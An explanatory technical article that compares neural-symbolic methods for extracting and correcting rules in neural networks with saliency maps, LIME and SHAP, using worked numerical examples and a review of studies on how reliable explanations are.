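# How neural-symbolic systems revise what a network has learned, and how they compare with conventional explanation methods

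## Neural networks, logical rules and the cycle between them

A neural-symbolic system combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with knowledge written in a formal symbolic language, usually a logic. Researchers have built such systems since about 1990, at first mostly to give a network expert knowledge to start from. More recently, some have used logic to find out what a network has learned and to correct it. This work overlaps with the much larger field of explainable AI, whose best-known methods are saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, and LIME and SHAP, which score the influence of each input feature. These conventional methods explain a model without changing it, whereas a neural-symbolic system also lets a person correct a rule that describes the network and then train the network on the corrected rule.

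### Weights and loss

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this through several layers until it arrives at an output such as "zebra: 0.3". Before training the weights are random and the outputs are worthless. Training requires examples with known right answers and a loss, which is a formula for how far the outputs lie from those answers. If the photograph does show a zebra, the right output is 1, and one common loss is the square of the difference: (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program moves every weight a small step against its slope:

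new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. This procedure is called gradient descent, and after many thousands of steps the loss is usually much lower. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) also describes learning as changing the weights until they reflect the statistical properties of the data, after which the network can handle new examples.

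The procedure does not give any single weight a meaning. A photograph of a zebra changes many weights, and a photograph of a bus changes many of the same ones, so what the network learns about stripes is not stored in any particular place. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, call this a distributed representation, in which a list of continuous values stands for a concept. In a localist representation, such as a set of logical rules, each concept has its own identifier. According to Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, a network's knowledge therefore cannot be accessed directly to analyse, reuse or improve it. Improvement matters most here, because a network has no separate rule that someone could delete if it were wrong.

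### Rules about a network

The smallest part of a logical rule is the predicate, a symbol for a property or relation. The predicate stripe(x) is true of an object x if x has stripes. Connectives join predicates together: "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→). The symbol ∀ means "for all". So the everyday rule that all zebras have stripes becomes

∀x: zebra(x) → stripe(x)

Only one kind of thing breaks this rule, namely a zebra without stripes. A plain brown goat does not break it, and neither does a striped deckchair, because the rule places no demand on anything that is not a zebra. The direction of the arrow matters a good deal. Turned round, the rule becomes ∀x: stripe(x) → zebra(x), and the deckchair refutes it. A more sensible rule for recognising zebras needs two conditions:

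∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

Here equid(x) means that x belongs to the horse family. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, query an image classifier with rules like these.

In ordinary logic a predicate is either true or false, but a neural network produces values like 0.3, so logic applied to it has to work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Once zebra(x) stands for the network's zebra output, the rule that zebras have stripes is about how the network classifies images. It can then fail even though every real zebra has stripes, for example if the network labels plain red buses as zebras.

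"For all" also has a narrower meaning when applied to a network. In logic it can cover infinitely many objects, but here it covers only the images that someone has actually run through the network, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) point out in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*. They conjecture, but do not prove, that only reasoning on the symbols themselves can extend beyond what the network achieves by generalising from its data.

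### Explaining a model and changing it

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why a model labelled a particular photograph a zebra or refused a particular applicant a loan. A global explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, such as the conditions under which it outputs "zebra". In logical notation, a global explanation begins with "for all x", and a local one has a particular image in place of x. Even if reported income was the main factor in one woman's refusal, that alone does not reveal whether the model treats income differently for women and men in general.

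Neither logical rules nor saliency maps change a network when they are used only to explain it. In their 2024 paper, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez note that their logical queries only interpret the activity inside the network, so its behaviour stays the same until someone revises the rules and trains it further.

The two approaches differ, if at all, in what a person can do next. A developer who dislikes what a saliency map shows will typically gather different data, retrain the model and look again. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez object that this steers the model only indirectly, and that retraining commonly causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new. But the neural-symbolic remedy is also a form of retraining, so the second objection supports it only if training on a rule is shown to cause less forgetting than training on extra data.

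### The four steps

Besold and colleagues describe the neural-symbolic cycle in four steps: translating existing knowledge into a network, training it further on examples, running it (which they count as reasoning), and extracting symbolic knowledge from it. A single unit, or node, is enough to show all four steps.

Suppose the unit's output means "zebra" and its two inputs, equid and stripe, are each either 0 or 1. Both inputs have a weight of 1, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. One active input gives a sum of 1 and two give 2, so the unit switches on only for striped members of the horse family. The weights now encode the two-condition rule. The idea that simple threshold units can carry out logical operations goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. Suppose the unit is then trained on photographs in which only zebras are striped, and its weights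 become 0.7 for equid and 1.8 for stripe. A striped deckchair now gives a sum of 1.8, so the unit outputs "zebra". The unit's new rule can be extracted by trying every combination of inputs. Equid alone gives 0.7 and fails, stripe alone gives 1.8 and succeeds, and both together give 2.5 and succeed. The rule has become stripe(x) → zebra(x). Anyone reading it can see that the equid condition is missing, restore it, and start the cycle again.

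The example is easy because its two inputs have only four combinations. With thirty inputs there are more than a billion, so trying them all is not a practical way to extract rules from a large network.

The example inserts a rule by setting the weights directly. The alternative is to add a penalty that raises the loss whenever the network breaks the rule, and let gradient descent find weights that comply. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare insertion by either method to a compiler, which turns human-readable code into machine instructions, and extraction to a decompiler. The comparison slightly overstates how reliable insertion is, because a network trained with a penalty may obey the rule only most of the time, whereas compiled code does what its source code specifies.

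Besold and colleagues describe a fuller example from a driving simulator. The system, called the Neural Symbolic Cognitive Agent, could take in rules about good driving, for instance that a trainee who reaches an intersection with traffic coming from the right, and stops, earns a good evaluation. Such a rule depends on how close a car must be to count as approaching an intersection. That distance is vague, but the network could learn a value for it from the way people drove. In the experiment, five students each drove five test scenarios while the system received 43 measurements from the simulator and the scores of three driving instructors. It learned to produce scores similar to the instructors', and its developers could extract what it had learned as rules about events in time. Five students is a very small group, and Besold and colleagues call for further evaluation by driving experts.

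### From the 1990s to 2025

The cycle began with three steps, which Shavlik (1994) proposed in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*: insert rules into a network, refine them by training, and extract the improved rules. He summarised this as "approximately-correct symbolic information in, more-accurate symbolic information out". His group's KBANN system worked this way. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, trace a line from KBANN to a later system, CILP, which combined learning, reasoning and extraction in one network. CILP also replaced the hard on-off threshold of earlier designs with a smooth curve, because a hard threshold has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow.

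Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, then gave extraction a firmer theoretical basis by proving that their method is sound, meaning that the rules it produces hold of the network. For a restricted class that they call regular networks, they also proved it complete, meaning that it extracts every rule that holds. They handled other networks by splitting them into regular parts and combining the rules from each. In tests, they reported very high fidelity, which measures how often the extracted rules give the same output as the network. Bader and Hitzler later drew the whole process as a "neural-symbolic learning cycle" and described most work on integrated systems as belonging to it, though they observed that individual studies often dealt with only a part.

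d'Avila Garcez and Lamb acknowledge that present neural networks can represent only fragments of first-order logic, which uses variables and quantifiers such as "for all". Logic Tensor Networks, the framework Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used in their experiments, avoid this limitation by translating the rules into the loss, so the network does not have to carry out the logic itself.

In Shavlik's approach, an expert supplied roughly correct rules, and training on data corrected them. A person can now also use a rule to correct a network that has already learned from data, possibly without any rules, as in the zebra work. Shavlik's approach depended much less on the expert being right, because training would change rules that fitted the examples badly.

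In *Neurosymbolic AI* (December 2025), d'Avila Garcez summarized the cycle as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". One extracts knowledge from a partly trained network, reasons about it formally, puts the consolidated knowledge back, and trains again. Reasoning here differs from the third step described in 2017 because it is done on the extracted rules, outside the network, and its conclusions can extend beyond the examples. His example is the relation "greater than". If a network has learned to compare towers of blocks, someone might extract the rule that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. The rule holds for towers of any height and also applies to comparing handwritten digits. Whether the network itself follows the rule on very tall towers depends on how faithfully the rule describes the network.

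He considers extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for large language models, so he proposes extracting from small parts of a network during training. He hopes that repeating the cycle will bring a network closer to the truth about the world, but says there are no guarantees.

### The claim

In 2021 Wagner and d'Avila Garcez wrote that present explainability methods "do not provide an ability to act on extracted information". They repeated the sentence in 2024 but added the qualification "With very few exceptions". Together with their claims about their own method, this amounts to an argument that conventional explanation lets users find a fault in a model but not act on it, while the neural-symbolic cycle lets them do both.

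The first half can mean two things. The weaker reading is that a SHAP value or a saliency map only describes the model, and computing one does not alter it. This is true and not very controversial. The second, much stronger reading is that nobody has a systematic way to turn such a description into a correction. According to the qualification added in 2024, this is not entirely true. The choice between the cycle and conventional explanation depends mostly on the stronger reading.

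In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that penalties in the loss encourage a network to follow a rule but do not guarantee that it will do so on future inputs. They also note that a symbolic explanation can be faithful to the logical part of a system without explaining how the network arrived at its symbols. For example, a rule about stripes does not show what the network treats as a stripe.

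Another 2021 paper by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, presents the cycle as a complement to conventional explanation methods rather than a rival to compare directly with them. It uses one such method, SHAP, within the cycle to correct models that predict income, credit risk and reoffending. The user queries the network, and any desired rule whose truth value falls below a chosen minimum is added to the rules for further training. SHAP then helps reveal faults the user did not think to ask about, such as a model that uses reported income differently for men and women. The user writes a constraint against the fault, training resumes from the saved weights, and the process stops once a new SHAP explanation shows less bias. Because SHAP helps both to find the fault and to judge the repair, an error in the SHAP values could lead the user to correct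 the wrong fault or stop too early.

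## How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP explain a network, and how reliable they are

How likely such an error is depends on what SHAP and the other conventional methods calculate. Each gives every part of an input an attribution, a number for its influence on the output, but they arrive at that number in different ways. A very small credit model is enough to compare them. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula

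score = 0.2 + 0.3 × income + 0.1 × savings + 0.2 × income × savings

where each feature is 1 if high and 0 if low. Half of all applicants have a high income and half have high savings, independently of each other. Because of the last term, the two are worth more together than separately. An applicant with both scores 0.8, one with only a high income 0.5, one with only high savings 0.3 and one with neither 0.2, which makes the average score 0.45. The applicant to explain has both.

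### Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency applies the calculus of gradient descent to the inputs. It holds the weights fixed and measures how fast the output S would rise if input x_j rose a little:

attribution of x_j = ∂S/∂x_j

If the credit formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, the slope for income for this applicant is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, and the slope for savings is 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. For a photograph, the program calculates a slope for every pixel and makes a saliency map by showing larger slopes as brighter pixels.

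A slope describes only very small changes. If a network is already certain that it has a zebra, its output may have levelled off, and the stripes then get a slope near zero even though they produced the certainty. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from a baseline input b, which stands for the absence of all features, to the actual input x:

attribution of x_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_j at b + α(x − b) dα

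If the baseline is an applicant with neither feature, the slope for income at a fraction α of the way along the path is 0.3 + 0.2α, which averages 0.4. The slope for savings averages 0.2. The two attributions add up to 0.6, exactly the difference between the applicant's 0.8 and the baseline's 0.2, a property called completeness. The attributions also depend on the baseline. For images it is often a black picture, which makes x_j − b_j zero for every black pixel, so a zebra's black stripes receive no attribution however much the network relies on them.

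Grad-CAM works on regions of an image. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, ends its image processing with a set of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the picture the network detected some pattern. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the calculation in two steps. Grad-CAM first averages the slope of the class score over all the cells of a feature map A^k, which gives that map a weight α_k. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

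Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

If two maps have weights 0.6 and −0.2, a cell with values 2 and 1 in those maps gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. A cell with values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0. The result is a blurry patch over the part of the picture that raised the score.

Two variants of gradient saliency appear in many of the tests. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

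### LIME and SHAP

LIME needs no slopes and no access to the weights. It makes many altered copies of the input (for a photograph, usually by hiding patches of it), runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the fit as regularised least squares. For copies z near the input, this means choosing a constant c and weights w that minimise

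average of (f(z) − c − w · z)² + λ‖w‖²

where f is the model and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The fitted weights are the explanation. For the credit applicant, with copies scattered evenly around the input and a negligible penalty, LIME returns 0.5 for income and 0.3 for savings, the same as the gradient. The two come apart on a jagged function, where the slope at one point can differ a good deal from the trend around it.

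SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's share is its marginal contribution, meaning the change in the average output when the feature joins a set of known features, averaged over all the sets it could join. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, state it for d features as

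Φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j. In the usual version of SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from across the dataset.

In the credit model, v is 0.45 when no feature is known. With income known to be high, savings can be low or high, so v is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. With only savings known, v is (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55, and with both known it is 0.8. For two features the factorial weights are both ½, so

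income: ½ × (0.65 − 0.45) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.225

savings: ½ × (0.55 − 0.45) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.65) = 0.125

The values add up to 0.35, the difference between this applicant's score and the average, so SHAP is also complete. But dropping to a low income would cut the applicant's score from 0.8 to 0.3, a loss of 0.5, not the 0.225 that SHAP assigns to income.

| Method | Income | Savings | Meaning of the numbers |
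|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.3 | slope of the score at this applicant |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.3 | weights of the best linear fit nearby |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.2 | shares of the gap to an applicant with neither |
| SHAP | 0.225 | 0.125 | shares of the gap to the average score |

### What the methods offer

These methods need no list of concepts, labelled examples of them or further training. LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, so they also work on decision trees and on models whose weights are secret. Gradient saliency takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In experiments on tables of data, Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 steps for integrated gradients and 100 altered copies for LIME. SHAP needed more computation, with 500 sets of features averaged over 100 examples each, or about 50,000 evaluations for one explanation, but still far less than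 retraining a large network.

The methods are also provably right for simple models. Günther and colleagues note that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model, and that SHAP does the same for linear models and for models that add up a separate function of each feature.

The most important advantage of these methods for correcting a network is that the user does not have to know what to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in 2016 to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. LIME can highlight snow without anyone defining it, whereas a logical rule about snow cannot be tested until someone defines a predicate for snow.

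### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map can look convincing yet have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by destroying what networks had learned and checking whether the maps changed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They used Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new images.

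Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, and a combination of it with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. The method multiplies slopes by the input, so the outline of the input shows through even if the slopes are noise.

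*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the 2018 tests depend on the images. When a picture contains one object, a map of its outline looks reasonable whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks that classify by only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This weakens the case for ranking methods by the 2018 tests, but it does not explain why the guided-backpropagation maps barely changed on Inception v3. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the random-weights check, to a newer type of image classifier, and finds that the classifier's maps change greatly when its weights are random.

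The tests can only rule a method out, because a map that depends on the weights may still mislead people about what the network relies on.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

The wolf classifier relied on a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal such cues to someone who does not expect them. The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of the training images. They classed a network as spurious if adding the cue to images from other classes switched its prediction to the cue's class for more than 85% of them,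 and as normal if that share stayed below 10% for every cue.

The comparison used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps of spurious networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag, so the maps find a visible cue when it is in the picture. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also gave false alarms, because those of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the tag-only map.

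Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the cue, to imitate a user who does not know about it. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both kinds of network (0.75), which would not alert anyone. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the stated scale, so their maps did differ, but the score does not measure whether a person would read the difference as a warning. The condition is also rather harsh, because a cue common enough for a network to learn will usually appear in some of the images that a developer inspects.

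The accompanying user study provides more direct evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew about possible spurious cues. Whether or not participants knew, the median rating for spurious models was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. The only group that clearly rejected the spurious models, with a median of 2, knew about the possible cues and used concept activation vectors, which test for a concept the user names. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for unsuspecting users. That seems right if effectiveness means rejecting a bad model, but uninformed users of SmoothGrad gave normal models a median of 4 and spurious models a median of 3, so the maps apparently made them somewhat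 more cautious about the spurious ones.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, since in their own trial pure noise scored about as well as an ideal explanation on two of the three measures. They trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks on simple computer-generated shapes, then replaced the human user with a classifier trained to tell from a single saliency map which kind of network had produced it. On networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was higher, between 84% and 90%, on images that lacked the cue but belonged to the class associated with it.

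So the maps contain a good deal of information about cues that are not in the picture, though often in a form people cannot see. But the classifier learned to find it from dozens of networks already labeled "spurious" or "clean", and a developer who does not suspect a cue has no such collection.

### What people take from an explanation

Other user studies have had mixed results. According to Adebayo and colleagues' review, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its output on new images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found the maps no more effective than showing the most similar training images. People also have difficulty with models simpler than neural networks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) gave participants the coefficients of a linear model of house prices, which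 fully describe how it works, but the participants still struggled to spot its mistakes.

Explanations can mislead partly because people read more into them than they contain. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw a SHAP chart and two other kinds of explanation. They generally understood what an explanation showed directly, but when they wanted information it did not contain, they often inferred an answer from a plausible but invented assumption about how it worked. For instance, someone might see that a feature counted against the applicant and infer that raising it would help. Providing more explanations through a dashboard or a chatbot did not reliably correct the mistake. In an online study with 316 participants, it helped when a chatbot first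 pointed out what the current explanation could not support and then supplied a suitable one. A more accurate explanation method would not remove these misreadings, because they come from the reader's assumptions.

### Deception, disagreement and chance

LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, some of which have combinations of features that no real person has. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that recognises unrealistic inputs and applies a harmless rule to them, but applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants. The explanation then describes mostly the harmless rule. This attack requires a model builder who wants to deceive, so it is a serious problem for outside auditors but matters very little to developers trying to correct their own network.

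Explanations can also conflict without any of them being wrong. Günther and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2022), among others, as finding that different methods tend to give widely different results for the same model. Suppose a linear model computes a score as 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings, and an applicant's income is 0.1 above average and their savings are 0.4 above. The gradient ranks income first, by 0.5 to 0.3. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the distance from the average, so it ranks savings first, by 0.12 to 0.05. The gradient better shows what would change the score, while SHAP better shows why the score differs from the average. A user who does not know which of these a chart shows can easily correct the wrong thing.

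Even a single method can rank features differently from one training run to the next. If two features are strongly correlated, a model can rely on either and predict equally well, and the random start of training may decide which it uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that in that case no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same across retrainings and put every pair of features in order. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable SHAP attributions. In its example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio can each rank first in about half of 20 retrainings.

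Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied. But this requires retraining, which SHAP otherwise avoids. The fairness procedure of Wagner and d'Avila Garcez uses a fall in SHAP-measured bias as the signal to stop, and the reversals suggest that some of that fall could be due to chance. Training that resumes from saved weights probably varies less than training from a new random start, but someone would have to measure this.

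### Limits for complex models

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method with both properties can give a general guarantee about how a model responds to changes.

With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f. Changing the model far from the applicant, while leaving it the same nearby, changes the average and can therefore give the attribution any value. One can thus construct two models with identical attributions, one whose output rises with the feature near the applicant and one whose output falls. Anyone who has only the attribution cannot tell them apart. By the theorem, if a test based on attributions must work for every model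 in a sufficiently rich class, which includes neural networks of moderate size, its rate of correct detections cannot exceed its rate of false alarms, so it can do no better than random guessing.

This is a worst case, and attributions could be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions show if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether they show if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method did about as well as guessing, but these tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually read a saliency map by regions.

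Günther and colleagues argue that gradients and SHAP values are informative only if enough is already known about the model. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. The gradient is informative if the model is known to be linear, because the slope and one output then determine it completely. It is also informative if slopes and curvature are known to be small, but not if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at a point may then describe only a tiny, rapid ripple. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. In the methods' favour, the paper mentions that networks trained to resist small disturbances of the input often have gradients that people can interpret.

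*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a particular explanation can be trusted. In its example, a model predicts heart disease, and a chart shows the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar ones. The values rise with age, so a doctor would conclude that the predicted risk rises too. But changing only the patient's age lowered the prediction. The SHAP values of the other features had also shifted with age, and the chart leaves them out. The proposed card varies the age of every patient in the group and draws a band around the chart showing the largest and smallest resulting changes. The doctor's reading is roughly right if the band is narrow, but a wide band means that the chart cannot support it.

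Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a model directly by running it again on altered inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to ten particular pixels, perhaps those of a watermark, and there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, which is fewer than SHAP needed for a single explanation in their experiments. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The user must also choose beforehand which pixels to vary and how large an effect counts, whereas a saliency map can draw attention to something the user had not thought to test, such as the snow behind a wolf.

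## Querying a trained network with logical rules

To test whether a network connects stripes with zebras, a user needs a way to refer to stripes in general, because stripes appear at different pixels in different photographs, unlike a watermark, which may always occupy the same ones. A predicate such as stripe(x) can serve this purpose once it is linked to numbers that the network computes. In Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), this link is called grounding. The predicate zebra(x) is easy to ground because the image classifier already has a zebra output. The classifier has no output for stripes or for the horse family as a whole, so the user has to look for those concepts in its internal activity.

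### Attaching a symbol to a network

To ground stripe(x), the user collects photographs of striped things and about as many without stripes, runs them all through the network, and records one layer's activity as a list of numbers for each photograph. The user then fits a linear probe to these lists. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total s, and typically converts s to a value between 0 and 1 using 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the value is close to 1 for striped photographs and close to 0 for the rest.

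Suppose the layer has only two units, with activities 2.0 and 0.5 for a new photograph, and the fitted probe has weights 1.2 and −0.8 and a constant of −0.6. The total is 1.2 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.4. The curve turns this into 0.80, which is the value of stripe(x) for this photograph.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez did this with GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They fitted probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family, using 150 images of each concept and an equal number of negative examples. The images came from a separate dataset, so a user can define a concept that nobody had in mind when training the network.

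They adapted the idea from concept activation vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, fitted the same kind of classifier but kept only its direction v, which is the list of probe weights scaled to length 1. In the example v is about (0.83, −0.55). They then calculated how fast the zebra score h rises if the layer's activity moves a little in that direction:

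S = (slopes of h with respect to the layer's activity) · v

If the two slopes are 0.5 and 0.1, S is 0.5 × 0.83 − 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.36. Because S is positive, making this image's activity more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use the probe's output without the slope. Their stripe(x) measures how much the layer's activity resembles the activity that striped photographs produce, and it does not depend on whether the zebra score responds to stripes.

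### What a probe can and cannot prove

Any collection of images, even a random one, yields a probe. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times, with different random negative examples. They discard a concept unless its TCAV scores across these runs show a statistically significant difference from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the test removed a high but meaningless score for dots in the zebra class. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report no comparable test for their predicates.

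A linear probe has to be tested on photographs that were not used to fit it, because success on the fitting photographs is weak evidence. The layer just before GoogLeNet's classifier holds at least 1,024 numbers per image, and a probe with that many weights can almost always separate 300 images perfectly, however they are divided into two groups. When Kim and colleagues tested their probes on new photographs, colours were easy to detect in every layer, while objects and people were easier to detect in later layers. A probe may therefore fail because it is attached to the wrong layer.

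Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, mention the standard objection that the probe is trained separately from the network and may detect a correlation the network does not use. For example, a classifier might recognise zebras by the dry grass around them, while the probed layer also carries information about stripes. As long as every zebra in the test photographs is striped and stands on grass, the rule zebra(x) → stripe(x) gets a very high truth value, although the stripes have no effect on the output. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez write that this query gives an insight into how important stripes are for the zebra output, but it more accurately measures how reliably stripes and the zebra output occur together.

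There are two ways to better identify what the network uses. One is to choose photographs that show the concepts separately, such as a zebra in a concrete stall and a plain horse on the savannah. The other is to change the network's activity and observe the output. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bau and colleagues removed the units that represented trees in an image generator, and the generator then produced pictures with fewer trees. The slope in TCAV is a milder version of this test, since it predicts the effect of a very small change.

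To check the slope, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on photographs with no caption to see whether it used the picture or the caption. All four recognised cabs mainly by the picture, but which one they used for cucumbers depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. This is good evidence for TCAV, but not for a predicate that omits the slope.

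### Real Logic

Once each predicate has a value between 0 and 1, the connectives need formulas that work on such values. Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced a logic for this purpose, Real Logic, in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016). The framework is still growing, and *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) extends it to reasoning about time. The version that matters here is the one that Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Logic Tensor Networks*, set out:

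| Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| if a then c | 1 − a + ac |

The last formula is the Reichenbach implication. If all values are exactly 0 or 1, the table agrees with ordinary logic.

Take a photograph for which equid(x) is 0.9, stripe(x) is 0.8 and zebra(x) is 0.1. The network registers a striped member of the horse family but does not classify it as a zebra, so the rule equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x) should get a low value. The "if" part is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the whole rule is

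1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.352

The shortfall from 1 is 0.648, which is the truth of the "if" part (0.72) times the falsity of the "then" part (0.9).

The value 0.352 depends on the formulas chosen for the connectives and is not the probability that the rule is true. Other formulas are equally legitimate as logic but give different values. The same photograph scores 0.2 with the minimum for "and" and max(1 − a, c) for "if ... then", and 0.4 with the Łukasiewicz operators, which add and subtract instead of multiplying. The Reichenbach implication also gives odd results for uncertain inputs. "If x is a zebra, then x is a zebra" should be fully true, but it scores only 0.75 when zebra(x) is 0.5. Truth values can be compared as long as the operators stay the same, but a cut-off such as 0.9 is meaningful only for a given set of operators.

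### "For all" and vacuous truth

A rule about the network in general needs one number for many images. Badreddine and colleagues calculate "for all" from the errors, meaning the distances of the individual truth values a_i from 1:

for all = 1 − (average of (1 − a_i)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger p gives more weight to the images that least satisfy the rule, and as p grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest value.

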